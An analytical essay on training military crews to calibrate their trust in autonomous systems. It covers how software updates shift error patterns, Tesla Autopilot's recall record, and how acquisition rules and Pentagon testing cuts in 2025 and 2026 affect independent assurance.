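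The gunners also had a low opinion of the robots' self-driving, though they didn't use it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the drivers influenced them. If so, one member's bad experience can give the whole crew a bad first impression, and instructors need to ask what each opinion is based on. The trial was small, but it suggests that before trying to change soldiers' trust, instructors should get the machine's failure rate for the task and compare it with how well the soldiers do the task by hand.

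### What a training program should contain

Failure cases from test data should come first in training, because ordinary practice may not include any. If a classifier makes an average of one error in 200 cases, a trainee who works through 200 cases has about a 37 percent chance of seeing no errors. Trainers can take recorded errors from the map of where the system fails, show what each looked like on the screen, and mix them with similar cases the system got right. The set should include every important kind of error, because the experiment by Sauer and colleagues suggests that practice on one kind may not carry over to another.

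These drills contain far more errors than trainees will meet in service, so instructors should tell trainees the true error rate and then run longer exercises in which errors are as rare as the tests suggest. At a rate of one error in 200 cases, an exercise of 400 cases would contain about two errors. That is too few to grade one trainee, but across 50 trainees there would be about 100 errors, enough to show whether the course is working.

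Patriot's rote drills prepared crews for events they already expected. Surprise scenarios should instead combine conditions that trainees have met only separately, such as a misleading flight path and a failed identification signal. Some exercises should contain no surprise, because crews who know one is coming will be more alert than on an ordinary watch. In their work on certifying autonomous systems, Lyons and colleagues propose training with scenarios of varying difficulty to test both the machine and the operator's trust in it. Trainers and testers could share the same scenarios, so that each group learns of weaknesses the other finds.

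Instructors should score these exercises by both error rates described earlier, because a trainee who becomes suspicious of everything will accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones. In 2018 the Navy researchers Anania and Killilea outlined a protocol for measuring trust within a training session, which could help distinguish distrust from a failure to notice.

Operators need to practise without the system because they have to take over when it fails. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) cites Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automation takes over the skills people will need when it breaks down. It is also likely to break down in difficult conditions. In *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers, participants agreed that their automation worked well in normal running and strongly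 disagreed that it worked well during disruption. They had learned to distinguish when to trust it, but it helped least when they were busiest. Manual practice should therefore concentrate on the difficult conditions where the system is weakest. It also shows operators how well they perform alone, which they need to know before deciding whether to take over.

*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a War on the Rocks article by two serving officers and a researcher, recommends teaching operators how people come to trust machines, as well as what the machine can do. It cites drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front than other drivers did, and argues from road safety research that awareness of such habits helps people correct them. Such awareness is easy to teach, but there is less evidence that it works for weapon crews, so it should supplement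 practice on failures rather than replace it.

No single refresher interval will suit every system, and the experiment by Sauer and colleagues, which tested people a week after training, was too short to establish one. A force can find the interval by testing separate groups of operators at different times after training. Suppose operators catch 90 percent of planted errors immediately, 80 percent after three months and 65 percent after six, and the commander requires at least 75 percent. If the decline between three and six months is steady, operators need a refresher about every four months. They would need retraining sooner if an update changed the system's errors.

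Simulators that reproduce the real system's faults make frequent refreshers practical. A training center could add each new failure from the field to its scenarios, much as Mezzacappa and colleagues drew on earlier exercises for their virtual environment. Some of the most important faults may be the hardest to simulate. Raytheon, for example, could not reproduce Patriot's false tracks before the 2003 war. When a fault cannot be simulated, training with recordings of it is better than nothing.

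The results should also go back to the people who write the rules for using the system. If fully trained crews still miss half of the planted errors in the time available, their commander may need to change those rules instead of ordering more training. In 2012 the Defense Science Board asked for a single reporting system where operators in every service could describe how autonomous systems behaved in training and on missions.

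## Keeping trust matched after software updates and changed conditions

Training matches a crew's trust to the system as it was during the course. A military system may then serve for decades, while its software, surroundings, tasks and operators all change. Trust that matched the system's reliability at fielding can therefore become too high or too low, even if no one makes a mistake.

### Why calibrated trust goes stale

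Software changes are the most obvious cause of mismatched trust, although operators may not notice them. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) notes that ordinary software updates often change something users can see, while an update to an AI model can change its behavior without any visible sign. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem update opacity and considers it worst for users who already know a system well. These users have learned when to rely on its outputs and when to reject them, and an update may make that knowledge wrong.

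Manufacturers sometimes have a reason to understate a change. War on the Rocks describes how Boeing moved the engines on its 737 MAX, which changed how the aircraft flew, and then added software to make it handle like an older 737. This let Boeing sell it as an update and avoid the pilot training that a new aircraft would have required. On two flights, a faulty sensor reading led the software to push the aircraft into repeated dives, and everyone on board died. Pilots' good reasons for trusting the 737 came from earlier models.

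Trust can also stop matching reliability when the software hasn't changed. As the earlier air defense example showed, a hostile label is less likely to be correct when hostile tracks are rarer. If the enemy stops flying, a crew that learned to trust the label in the first month of a war will trust it far too much in the second. Enemies also adapt, for instance by copying whatever shape or flight path the classifier gets wrong. New tasks can also make existing trust misplaced, as when the Army carried its confidence in Patriot over from defending against Scuds to operating in crowded airspace.

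If a third of operators leave each year, only about 44 percent of those who trained on the original software remain after two years. Their replacements learn partly from colleagues, who may warn them about faults that engineers have already fixed and leave out faults that later updates introduced.

### An update that improves the average and misleads the crew

A hypothetical system identifies vehicles correctly 90 percent of the time everywhere. An update raises its accuracy to 98 percent in open ground but lowers it to 80 percent in towns. Crews use it in open ground 70 percent of the time and in towns the rest, so its average accuracy rises to 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 80 = 92.6 percent. The table gives the expected errors in 1,000 identifications.

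| | Open ground (700) | Towns (300) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before the update | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Errors after the update | 14 | 60 | 74 |

Crews who still expect 90 percent now trust the system too little in open ground and too much in towns, where errors have doubled. A program manager would reasonably report an improvement, but announcing the new average would make the overtrust in towns slightly worse, because crews would raise their expectations everywhere.

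The damage depends on which identifications crews accept without checking. Suppose the mission justifies accepting an unchecked identification only if it is at least 85 percent likely to be right. Before the update, crews should accept every identification. Afterwards, they should check every one made in towns. If checks catch all errors, a crew that knows to do this lets 14 errors through, while a crew that still accepts everything lets 74 through. Most of the update's benefit therefore depends on telling the crew about it.

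The average also holds only for the original mix of terrain. If fighting moves into towns and open ground falls below about 56 percent of use, the new version makes more errors overall than the old one did, even though the software has not changed since the update.

### Compatibility between versions

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned. Their compatibility score is

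C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, so a user can safely keep trusting the system wherever that trust was justified before. A score of 0 means the new version fails on every case the old one got right.

Testers have to run both versions on the same cases to find the score, because accuracy figures alone do not determine it. In the invented example, the old version was right 900 times in 1,000, and the new version made 74 errors. Between 30 and 74 of those errors could be new, so C could be between about 92 and 97 percent.

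Bansal and colleagues studied how compatibility affects people by having online workers inspect boxes for defects with an AI assistant called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing. Marvin was initially right 80 percent of the time and erred on boxes with particular visible features, such as blue squares. Workers could therefore learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, even though they could not learn to judge the boxes themselves.

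After 75 of the 150 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. One group of workers saw the same pattern of errors as before. A second group saw a narrower pattern, in which Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group saw some new errors. The second group did better than they would have without an update, but the third did worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

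The payments explain why. A worker who knew exactly when the original Marvin was wrong could earn an average of 3.2 cents a box. The update raised that maximum only to 3.4 cents, whereas a worker who lost track of the errors and accepted everything would average 1 cent. Knowing when Marvin was wrong was therefore worth much more than the update's five-point gain in accuracy. This result depends on the large penalty for errors, which Bansal and colleagues chose to imitate high-stakes work. Real errors also rarely follow a rule as neat as "blue squares", so crews may have a less exact understanding of them to lose in an update, and may take longer to replace it.

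Bansal and colleagues then measured compatibility in models that predict reoffending, credit default and deaths in hospital. They trained one version of each model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. Every successor performed better overall, but it got right only 40 to 76 percent of the cases the old version had got right. A jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is larger than most updates to a fielded system, so these figures probably overstate the usual disruption. However, the usual training method does not favor keeping the old version's correct predictions, whether the update is large or small.

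One remedy adds a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. Developers can choose the size of the penalty. The first gains in compatibility with the old version reduced accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduced it more.

Later work has found the same problem in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. Their negative flip rate is 1 − C. They looked for warning signs in small open models, such as low confidence or a large change from the previous version's output, but no single sign worked across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of cases back to the old model. In one coding test this repaired 29 percent of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other examples it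 produced no clear net gain, because the old model also gave wrong answers to some cases the new one had got right.

An update meant for one subject can change decisions on others. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, ask developers to declare before training which inputs an update should affect. They count any changed decision on other inputs as leakage. When they updated language models for a particular subject or policy, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions were on the declared inputs.

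Most changes to individual decisions outside the updated subject did not show up in overall accuracy. A medical update to one model raised its accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points, but 7.7 percent of its decisions on those subjects changed, with about 4.4 percent becoming right and 3.3 percent becoming wrong. A user who had learned where the model was reliable on legal questions would have found some of that knowledge out of date after the update.

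Usama and Qadir reduced leakage three- to sevenfold in many updates by also training the new model to repeat the old model's decisions on ordinary prompts. They could then show that fewer than 5 percent of decisions outside the region had changed, using a few hundred to a few thousand cases and without needing the correct answers. The method worked for multiple-choice decisions but not for open-ended chat, where just processing the same model's requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of responses. For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, crews could use such a guarantee to judge which parts of their experience still apply, but not whether the unchanged decisions were right.

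### A maintenance cycle for trust

Richard and colleagues argue that the decision to field an AI agent should be a continuing one, because some of the necessary evidence comes only from using it in service. The same reasoning applies to any system that changes. The table sets out a cycle for keeping operators' trust up to date, and lists the event that starts each step and who is responsible for it.

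| Step | What starts it | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Log performance and overrides | Every use of the system | The unit, with recorders from the program office |
| Detect drift | Errors in one condition pass an agreed limit, or the enemy, place or task changes | Analysts independent of the developer |
| Retest | A drift alarm, a new version, or old results reaching their expiry date | Operational testers |
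| Release or restrict | New test results, or an alarm too serious to wait for them | The official who answers for the system's use |
| Tell operators what changed | Any release, restriction or revised error rate | The program office, with testers approving the content |
| Retrain | New kinds of error, or crews failing a check on the new version | The training command |
| Revise procedures | An error rate crosses a limit on which a rule depends | Doctrine writers and the units' commanders |

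Override logs are easy to collect but can be misleading. In the invented example, crews who overtrust the system in towns will not override it more often there, so the log will look normal while errors double. A rise in overrides could mean that the system has become worse or that a new crew is suspicious of it. Analysts therefore also need a random sample of the outputs that crews accepted, and a way to check later which were right. War on the Rocks recommends monitoring operators as well as the AI, as military aviation already does with aircrew and aircraft.

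To detect drift, analysts could check 100 randomly chosen identifications from towns each week and investigate if 17 or more were wrong. At the old error rate of 10 percent, a sample would contain that many errors by chance about once a year. At the new rate of 20 percent, it would do so in about four weeks out of five, so analysts would almost certainly notice within a month. A sample from all terrain would miss the problem, because overall errors would fall from about 10 in 100 to about 7.

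In a war, analysts may wait months to learn whether a system's decisions were correct, if they ever do. They can still run the new version silently beside the old one and count the decisions on which the two differ, as Usama and Qadir do. The differences show where to look first, but this comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions share or a change in the enemy.

Directive 3000.09 already requires retesting after changes to a weapon. Testers should cover the conditions an update was meant to improve and a random sample of the others, since an update can also affect performance in those. They should report results for each condition, the compatibility score, and examples of new errors. An unchanged system also needs retesting when its circumstances change. The expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues propose for evidence about AI agents would help testers decide when earlier results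 no longer apply and a new baseline is needed.

The official who receives the results can do more than release or reject the update. Using the new version in open ground and the old one in towns would give an average accuracy of 95.6 percent, better than either version alone. But crews would have to know which version was running, and a vehicle crossing the edge of a town could have the wrong one. A simpler option would be to release the update everywhere but require a person to confirm identifications in towns. Returning to the old version altogether also carries risks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested language models that judge search results, found that reversing a successful upgrade can lose more correct judgments than the upgrade itself lost.

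Operators then need to hear what changed in terms they can act on. For the invented update, a useful notice would read: "In towns, expect one identification in five to be wrong, up from one in ten. Confirm each one before acting." Saying only that the update "improves overall accuracy" would be true but harmful, because operators wouldn't learn that the system had become less reliable in towns.

Showing operators how an update changed a system may work better than describing the change. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct a simple software agent that collected colored balls on a grid, then to judge whether each update had improved it. Some people watched the old and new versions side by side on the board where they had given their corrections. Others watched them on a board chosen because the two versions' scores differed most there.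 When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched the chosen board recognized this 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for those who watched the original board, even though everyone knew that updates could make the agent worse.

Yet people who saw the familiar board rated the demonstration higher on how well it showed the effect of their corrections. A force that chose its update briefings by asking crews which they liked could therefore choose the less informative kind. The participants were not experts and the task was a game, but a force could easily adapt the method by showing crews the recorded cases in which the two versions disagree, especially those the new version gets wrong.

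Retraining should concentrate on these cases and end with a check on whether crews accept fewer of the new errors without rejecting more correct outputs. A notice may be enough if an update moves no error rate across a limit that crews use. The invented update would require practice in towns, because crews there should now check outputs that they were previously right to accept.

The last step in the cycle is to revise procedures. A rule that permits automatic identification in towns is based on an error rate of 10 percent. Doctrine writers should record that figure beside the rule so that, when the rate changes, they can find every rule that depends on it. Analysts then use the revised rate as the baseline for detecting the next drift.

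### Tesla's Autopilot and the limits of a software fix

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, has a public record against which the cycle can be tested. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and Tesla can update it over the air. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died.

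Many of these drivers had time to act. In 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, it was at least five seconds. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet drivers had satisfied Tesla's own attention checks, so those checks were a poor guide to whether a driver was ready to intervene.

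The logging step was weak as well. Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to police in 2021 set off airbags. Damaged antennas and poor cellular coverage caused further gaps. NHTSA concluded that the true crash rate with Autopilot engaged was uncertain. A military force that learned about its system's errors only from the worst accidents would be similarly uncertain about how often those errors occurred.

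Tesla released the fix quickly once it and NHTSA agreed on a remedy. NHTSA began reviewing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. Tesla planned to start sending the fix to some cars on or shortly after that day, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add warnings and alerts.

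Tesla's recall update came without evidence that it worked. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering about 2.03 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes since the update and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns, which made it harder to tell which update had fixed which problem.

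Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because the number means little without the distance driven and even a good fix would leave some crashes. IoT World Today reports that the agency asked Tesla for mileage since the update, along with counts of warnings and of drivers suspended from Autopilot for inattention. Before releasing the update, a force following the cycle would have arranged to collect those figures and tried the fix on a small part of the fleet.

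Drivers' accounts suggest that the steps after release were the weakest. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 users of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, between March and July 2024. One said that after each update "you had to restart each trust again" by watching how the car behaved. Users said they received little official instruction and learned from YouTube, online groups and relatives. One driver said the car had handled a familiar intersection the same way 98 times out of 100, then did something different. A few occasionally drove by hand to keep in practice.

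Updates can also give drivers good reason to trust a system more. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) quotes a Tesla driver who distrusted automatic lane changes because the car often chose the wrong lane. An update then required confirmation before each lane change, and the driver's confidence grew after some smooth trips. That driver could see what had changed and test it safely. A notice and a training course should make this possible for everyone.

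The case only partly supports the cycle. It shows what happens when logs are incomplete, independent tests come after release and operators train themselves, but it includes no company that did all seven steps well for comparison. Seventeen volunteers, most of whom used the system for at least 90 percent of their driving, cannot represent millions of owners. Unlike Tesla, a military force can also order crews to attend a course and forbid them to use a software version until they have done so.

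### Small updates or large ones

Frequent updates repair faults sooner. If engineers finish fixes at a steady pace, a finished fix waits about two weeks on average for a monthly release and six months for an annual one. For a fault like Patriot's false tracks, every month of delay exposes friendly aircraft to a known danger. Small releases also make it easier to trace a new error to its cause.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that minor updates within one generation of a model can be less disruptive, although this depended on how researchers worded the instructions. The leakage that Usama and Qadir measured is a reason not to rely on this, because updates with a narrow purpose still changed decisions widely.

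Small changes also add up. Suppose each monthly update has a compatibility score of 98 percent. If the losses are unrelated and later updates restore none of them, after a year the system will still get right only about 78 percent of the cases it originally got right. A single annual update with a score of 90 percent would make less of the crews' knowledge out of date. Testers should therefore compare each release with the version on which crews last trained, as well as with the one it replaces, because twelve updates that each seem too minor for a course may together require one.

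Releasing larger updates less often allows more testing of each version. If testers can run 3,000 trials a year, dividing them among 12 versions leaves each with only 250. By the zero-failure bound, 250 trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 1.2 percent on the failure rate, compared with about 0.1 percent for 3,000, unless testers can show that earlier results still apply. Crews may also have barely learned one version's errors when the next arrives. The Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new AI models leaves little time for testing or for crews to learn.

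A sensible compromise is to time each update according to its effect on operators. Security patches and other changes that aren't meant to alter the system's decisions can go out as soon as tests confirm that they don't. Urgent safety fixes should also go out at once, with a notice and a temporary restriction wherever their effects are unknown. Changes that alter when crews should rely on the system can wait for a scheduled release, timed so that crews train on the new version before they deploy and keep it until they return.

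## Acquisition: paying for the feedback loops

Crews can train on an update before deploying only if someone has already paid for the course, the retest and the data testers need. Those payments depend on acquisition, the work of specifying, buying and supporting a military's equipment. Program managers settle much of this in the first contract, before any crew has used the system and while the manufacturer still has competitors.

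### What the contract has to secure

A requirement that a classifier be 95 percent accurate gives its manufacturer no reason to care whether crews notice the 5 percent it gets wrong. A requirement for the crew and machine together could limit the two error rates described earlier. For example, typical crews who have taken the standard course could be required to accept no more than 10 percent of wrong hostile labels and reject no more than 5 percent of right ones, with 50 tracks on the screen and 15 seconds to decide.

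The buyer has to budget for testing this. By the zero-failure bound, crews would need to face about 30 wrong hostile labels and accept none of them to show that they accept fewer than 10 percent of such labels. If the classifier wrongly labels one track in 200 as hostile, crews would see 30 only after about 6,000 tracks. A simulator that reproduces the classifier's real errors could present them much sooner, but the buyer has to order it along with the weapon. The Army had too few simulators for its 2006 Patriot test.

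Some programs already measure how autonomous systems affect their operators. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a competition worth up to $100 million for software that lets one person command many kinds of uncrewed vehicles. Evaluators test each entry live and assess whether it reduces the operator's workload. Workload is a useful measure, but it also falls when an operator stops checking the software's output, so a program that scored workload alone could reward overtrust.

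Clark and Patt argue in *New Pentagon Drone Program Needs Avoid Replicating Past Mistakes* that the Pentagon should assume from the start that operators will make up for the limits of autonomy. Their example is the Orca, a large uncrewed submarine that the Navy wanted to send on months-long patrols. The patrols proved infeasible without extensive human support, so the Navy gave it shorter minelaying trips. Planning for people early is sensible, but the Army made the same assumption about Patriot crews and never tested it. A requirement that covers the operators and the system together would force a program to test it.

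The contract also determines who can study the system's record. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts don't secure the rights to it. Lacking those rights could also stop analysts from checking which accepted outputs were wrong. A better contract would give the government each output, the software version that produced it and the operator's response, in a format that testers can read without the manufacturer's help. These rights are cheapest while several companies are competing, because once the military depends on one product, only its manufacturer can sell them.

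To diagnose failures, testers need access to the software as well as its records. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, Tate and Sparrow (2018) warn that a manufacturer may see the necessary instruments as an attempt to obtain intellectual property the government did not buy. The two sides can settle this before a failure makes it urgent by specifying the instruments in the contract and limiting who may see the results.

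Updates cost money for as long as the system is in service. Suppose each update costs $1 million to retest and $500,000 to teach to crews. Four updates a year for 20 years would cost $120 million. A program that set aside $10 million for all later testing and training would spend it in 20 months, and after that crews would receive new versions without learning how the system's errors had changed.

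Finally, someone must be able to refuse a release. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies could use this right of approval to block an update that nobody has tested with crews. The provision followed a dispute in which Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon used its Claude model, so its main purpose is to stop companies from restricting or disabling their products.

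Much depends on how agencies write this into contracts. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman says she is waiting to see what the policy looks like in a clause. A clause could define a material change by its effect on operators. It might cover any update that gets wrong more than 2 percent of the cases the old version got right, or that pushes an error rate past a limit that a rule depends on. The person who approves releases should not also be responsible for the schedule, or they will face the kind of pressure that Hawley's team faced over Patriot's software.

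### Buying by milestone and buying by experiment

Traditional American programs pass through formal decision points called milestones. Before Milestone B, engineers develop the technology and reduce its risks. After it, they are supposed to turn mature technology into a product at a predictable cost. Tate and Sparrow argue that autonomous systems don't fit this sequence, because no engineering theory yet predicts how well a given combination of algorithm and training data will perform a mission.

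They compare this with building a bridge. Engineers know how much weight a bridge will carry before they build it, and they test mainly to confirm that the builders followed the design. Designers of autonomous systems have to experiment, especially when the system works closely with people. Early autopilots could hold a heading and altitude fairly easily, but working out how pilots and autopilots should share control without occasional crashes was much harder.

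The experiments continue well after Milestone B, and a single fault they reveal might require new hardware, new software and a new concept of operations. But program managers traditionally have no authority over concepts of operation, training or the way people and machines work together, all of which Tate and Sparrow consider part of an autonomous system's design. A manager who learns that crews miss a certain error can pay engineers to change the display, but has to persuade another organization to change the training course.

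Costs are also hard to estimate, because the usual methods assume a known sequence of tasks. Suppose each round of testing, diagnosis and redesign has a 40 percent chance of fixing a fault. The program will need 2.5 rounds on average, and there is a 13 percent chance that the fault will remain after four. A budget for one round will usually be too small. Tate and Sparrow recommend updating the estimate throughout the program, but note that programs have strong political and organizational incentives not to. When money runs short, the easiest work to cut is the work scheduled late, including operational testing and training.

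Iterative buying suits such systems better. The buyer orders a small working version, gives it to users, and changes the next version according to what they find. But iteration can lose the set occasions that milestones give officials to refuse to continue. In a stream of small releases, each may look too minor to stop. Tate and Sparrow propose keeping a detailed log of the system's performance from the beginning, so that testers judge the accumulated evidence at each release. Ordinary testing, they say, aims for the least work that can show the system meets its threshold. They would call a system dependable only to the extent that testers had tried as hard as possible to prove otherwise and failed.

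Reforms announced in November 2025 address part of the problem. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, a newsletter for contractors, says that new portfolio acquisition executives can make rapid trade-offs across related programs. Program managers are to stay for at least four years, with incentives linked to results. A manager who stays that long is more likely to see how well crews work with the system. But an executive could also trade away testing for earlier delivery, and the temptation to do so depends on which results are rewarded.

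### How the Pentagon changed its rules in 2025 and 2026

The memorandum behind the November 2025 reform states that "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle" (quoted in Hastings, 2026, *Discussion on Hegseth memo*).

By then the Pentagon had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. War on the Rocks reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office's staff roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days to carry out the order. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list, though some may have needed little scrutiny. This office had repeatedly found Patriot training inadequate, and Directive 3000.09 relies on it to decide when a changed weapon needs more operational testing. The Pentagon's responsible AI office began writing clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a buyout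 program and an order to return to in-person work.

In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy called for adopting the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not in law. A companion memorandum, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), favors "continuous test and evaluation", which is close to what Tate and Sparrow wanted but requires testers.

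A rough calculation shows how many reviewers the 30-day target would require. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes to judge whether a model's answer is right and has 120 hours a month for this work. Checking 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, or about two reviewers for a month. If a model has 20 kinds of military task and each needs its own 3,000 answers, finishing in a month takes about 42 reviewers. The Pentagon now has eight authorized suppliers of frontier models for its most highly classified networks, up from one before May 2026. If each released four models a year, about 110 reviewers would have to work all year just to test the models, and tests with operators would need more people. The Pentagon could therefore test models seriously within 30 days, but only with a much larger staff than War on the Rocks describes.

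The June memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". The published text sets no deadline for deployment, although War on the Rocks says the memorandum requires it within a month. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain further rules. The published text gives officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI and to develop a curriculum that covers AI's limitations. It also provides for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress funds it. War on the Rocks criticizes the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance, the work of establishing that a system is reliable and controllable. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw much more continuity than change.

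### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare the new Autonomous Warfare Command and speed up purchases of drones and robots. He calls its method "warfighting acquisition". According to MeriTalk, it brings operators together with entrepreneurs and moves decisions and money closer to frontline units. Regional commanders will be able to choose different mixes of systems. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "Evidence will decide outcomes", with competitions, exercises and combat showing which systems to expand and which to cut. The letter gives no start date for operational testing.

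The project could close some of the feedback loops that failed before 2003. According to the National Law Review, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems is responsible for development and developmental testing, and a joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. If one organization both tests drones and trains their crews, test findings can inform training without passing between commands that can ignore each other. But the task force will be judging systems that it is under pressure to deploy. An outside tester could repeat a sample of its tests, which would preserve most of the speed.

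In a memorandum of 30 November that Vincent obtained, West and Strasiser told the services to expect direction on career fields for robotics by 4 December, planned to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the month, and wanted a nominee for commander by 7 January. The career fields may matter most for trust, because Patriot crews often moved to other jobs before they became experts. The Army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of systems including autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and equipment for breaching obstacles. Each system will need its own map of errors, training course and rules of use.

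On 5 December 2026, Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that members of Congress were still disputing provisions of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. Section 917 of the Senate committee's version would authorize a similar command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational tests, but the House version has no equivalent. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes the command's prospects in the act as weak. The November memorandum says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

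Two other provisions would affect trust more directly. The Senate draft would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Directive 3000.09 already says this, but a statute would be harder to set aside because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in law. Both chambers' bills would also let the services repair more of their own equipment, which could help them investigate faults without waiting for the manufacturer. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubts that major reforms of this kind will survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

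The money is equally uncertain. The administration asked for $53.6 billion for drones through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up money was also to come from a reconciliation bill. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that on 5 December the White House budget director acknowledged that reconciliation was probably no longer viable. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a Senate appropriations bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them through the ordinary budget.

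The choice between reconciliation and annual appropriations affects calibrated trust as well as the number of drones. The Pentagon argued that reconciliation suits large, one-time investments. Buying a first stock of drones might qualify, but retesting and retraining do not, because they are needed again after every update. House appropriators similarly argued that recurring purchases belong in annual appropriations. If a force bought a large fleet with one-time money but had no annual budget for testers and instructors, its crews would understand the drones' errors less each year.

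### Independent assurance and the cost of delay

One reason for independent assurance is that manufacturers want to sell a system and program offices want to deliver it, so neither gains much by looking for its worst failures. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks and lacks the means to check for itself whether Maven has improved since 2024. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

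Gallego (2026), the senator's June letter to Hegseth, raises a danger specific to war, which is that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights. An enemy who finds a weakness that allows this can wait to use it until it does the most damage. Until then, the weapon's record will look good.

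War on the Rocks also argues that testing speeds up adoption, because operators bypass systems when nobody has identified how they fail. The F-16 study only partly supports this, because flight tests alone did not convince squadron pilots. Test results help when someone turns them into experience that crews can learn from.

The Patriot case is a stronger argument for assurance, but it also shows that independence is not enough by itself. Doubling the test office's staff would not have helped if the Army's schools could still ignore its findings. Independent testers therefore need someone who can hold back a release, or restrict a system's use, until the responsible command acts on a serious finding.

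The main objection to all this is that it delays fielding. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* says that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them at scale. Troops may die for lack of a useful system, and no investigation will attribute their deaths to a testing schedule. Judging by the F-16 pull-up system's record since it was introduced, about one pilot probably died for each year the Air Force went without it, even in peacetime.

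The two dangers can be compared if someone is willing to estimate them. Suppose a test delays a system by t months, the system would save b lives a month, and the test has a chance q of finding a fault that would otherwise kill H people. The delay is worthwhile when

q × H > t × b.

If the system would save two lives a month and the test takes three months, the delay would lose six lives. If the test has a 20 percent chance of finding a fault that would kill 40 people, it would save eight lives on average, so the force should wait. At 10 percent it would save only four, so the force should field the system. These estimates will be rough, but making them at least requires both sides to state their assumptions. The rule also gives the force a reason to shorten t, for example through staged release.

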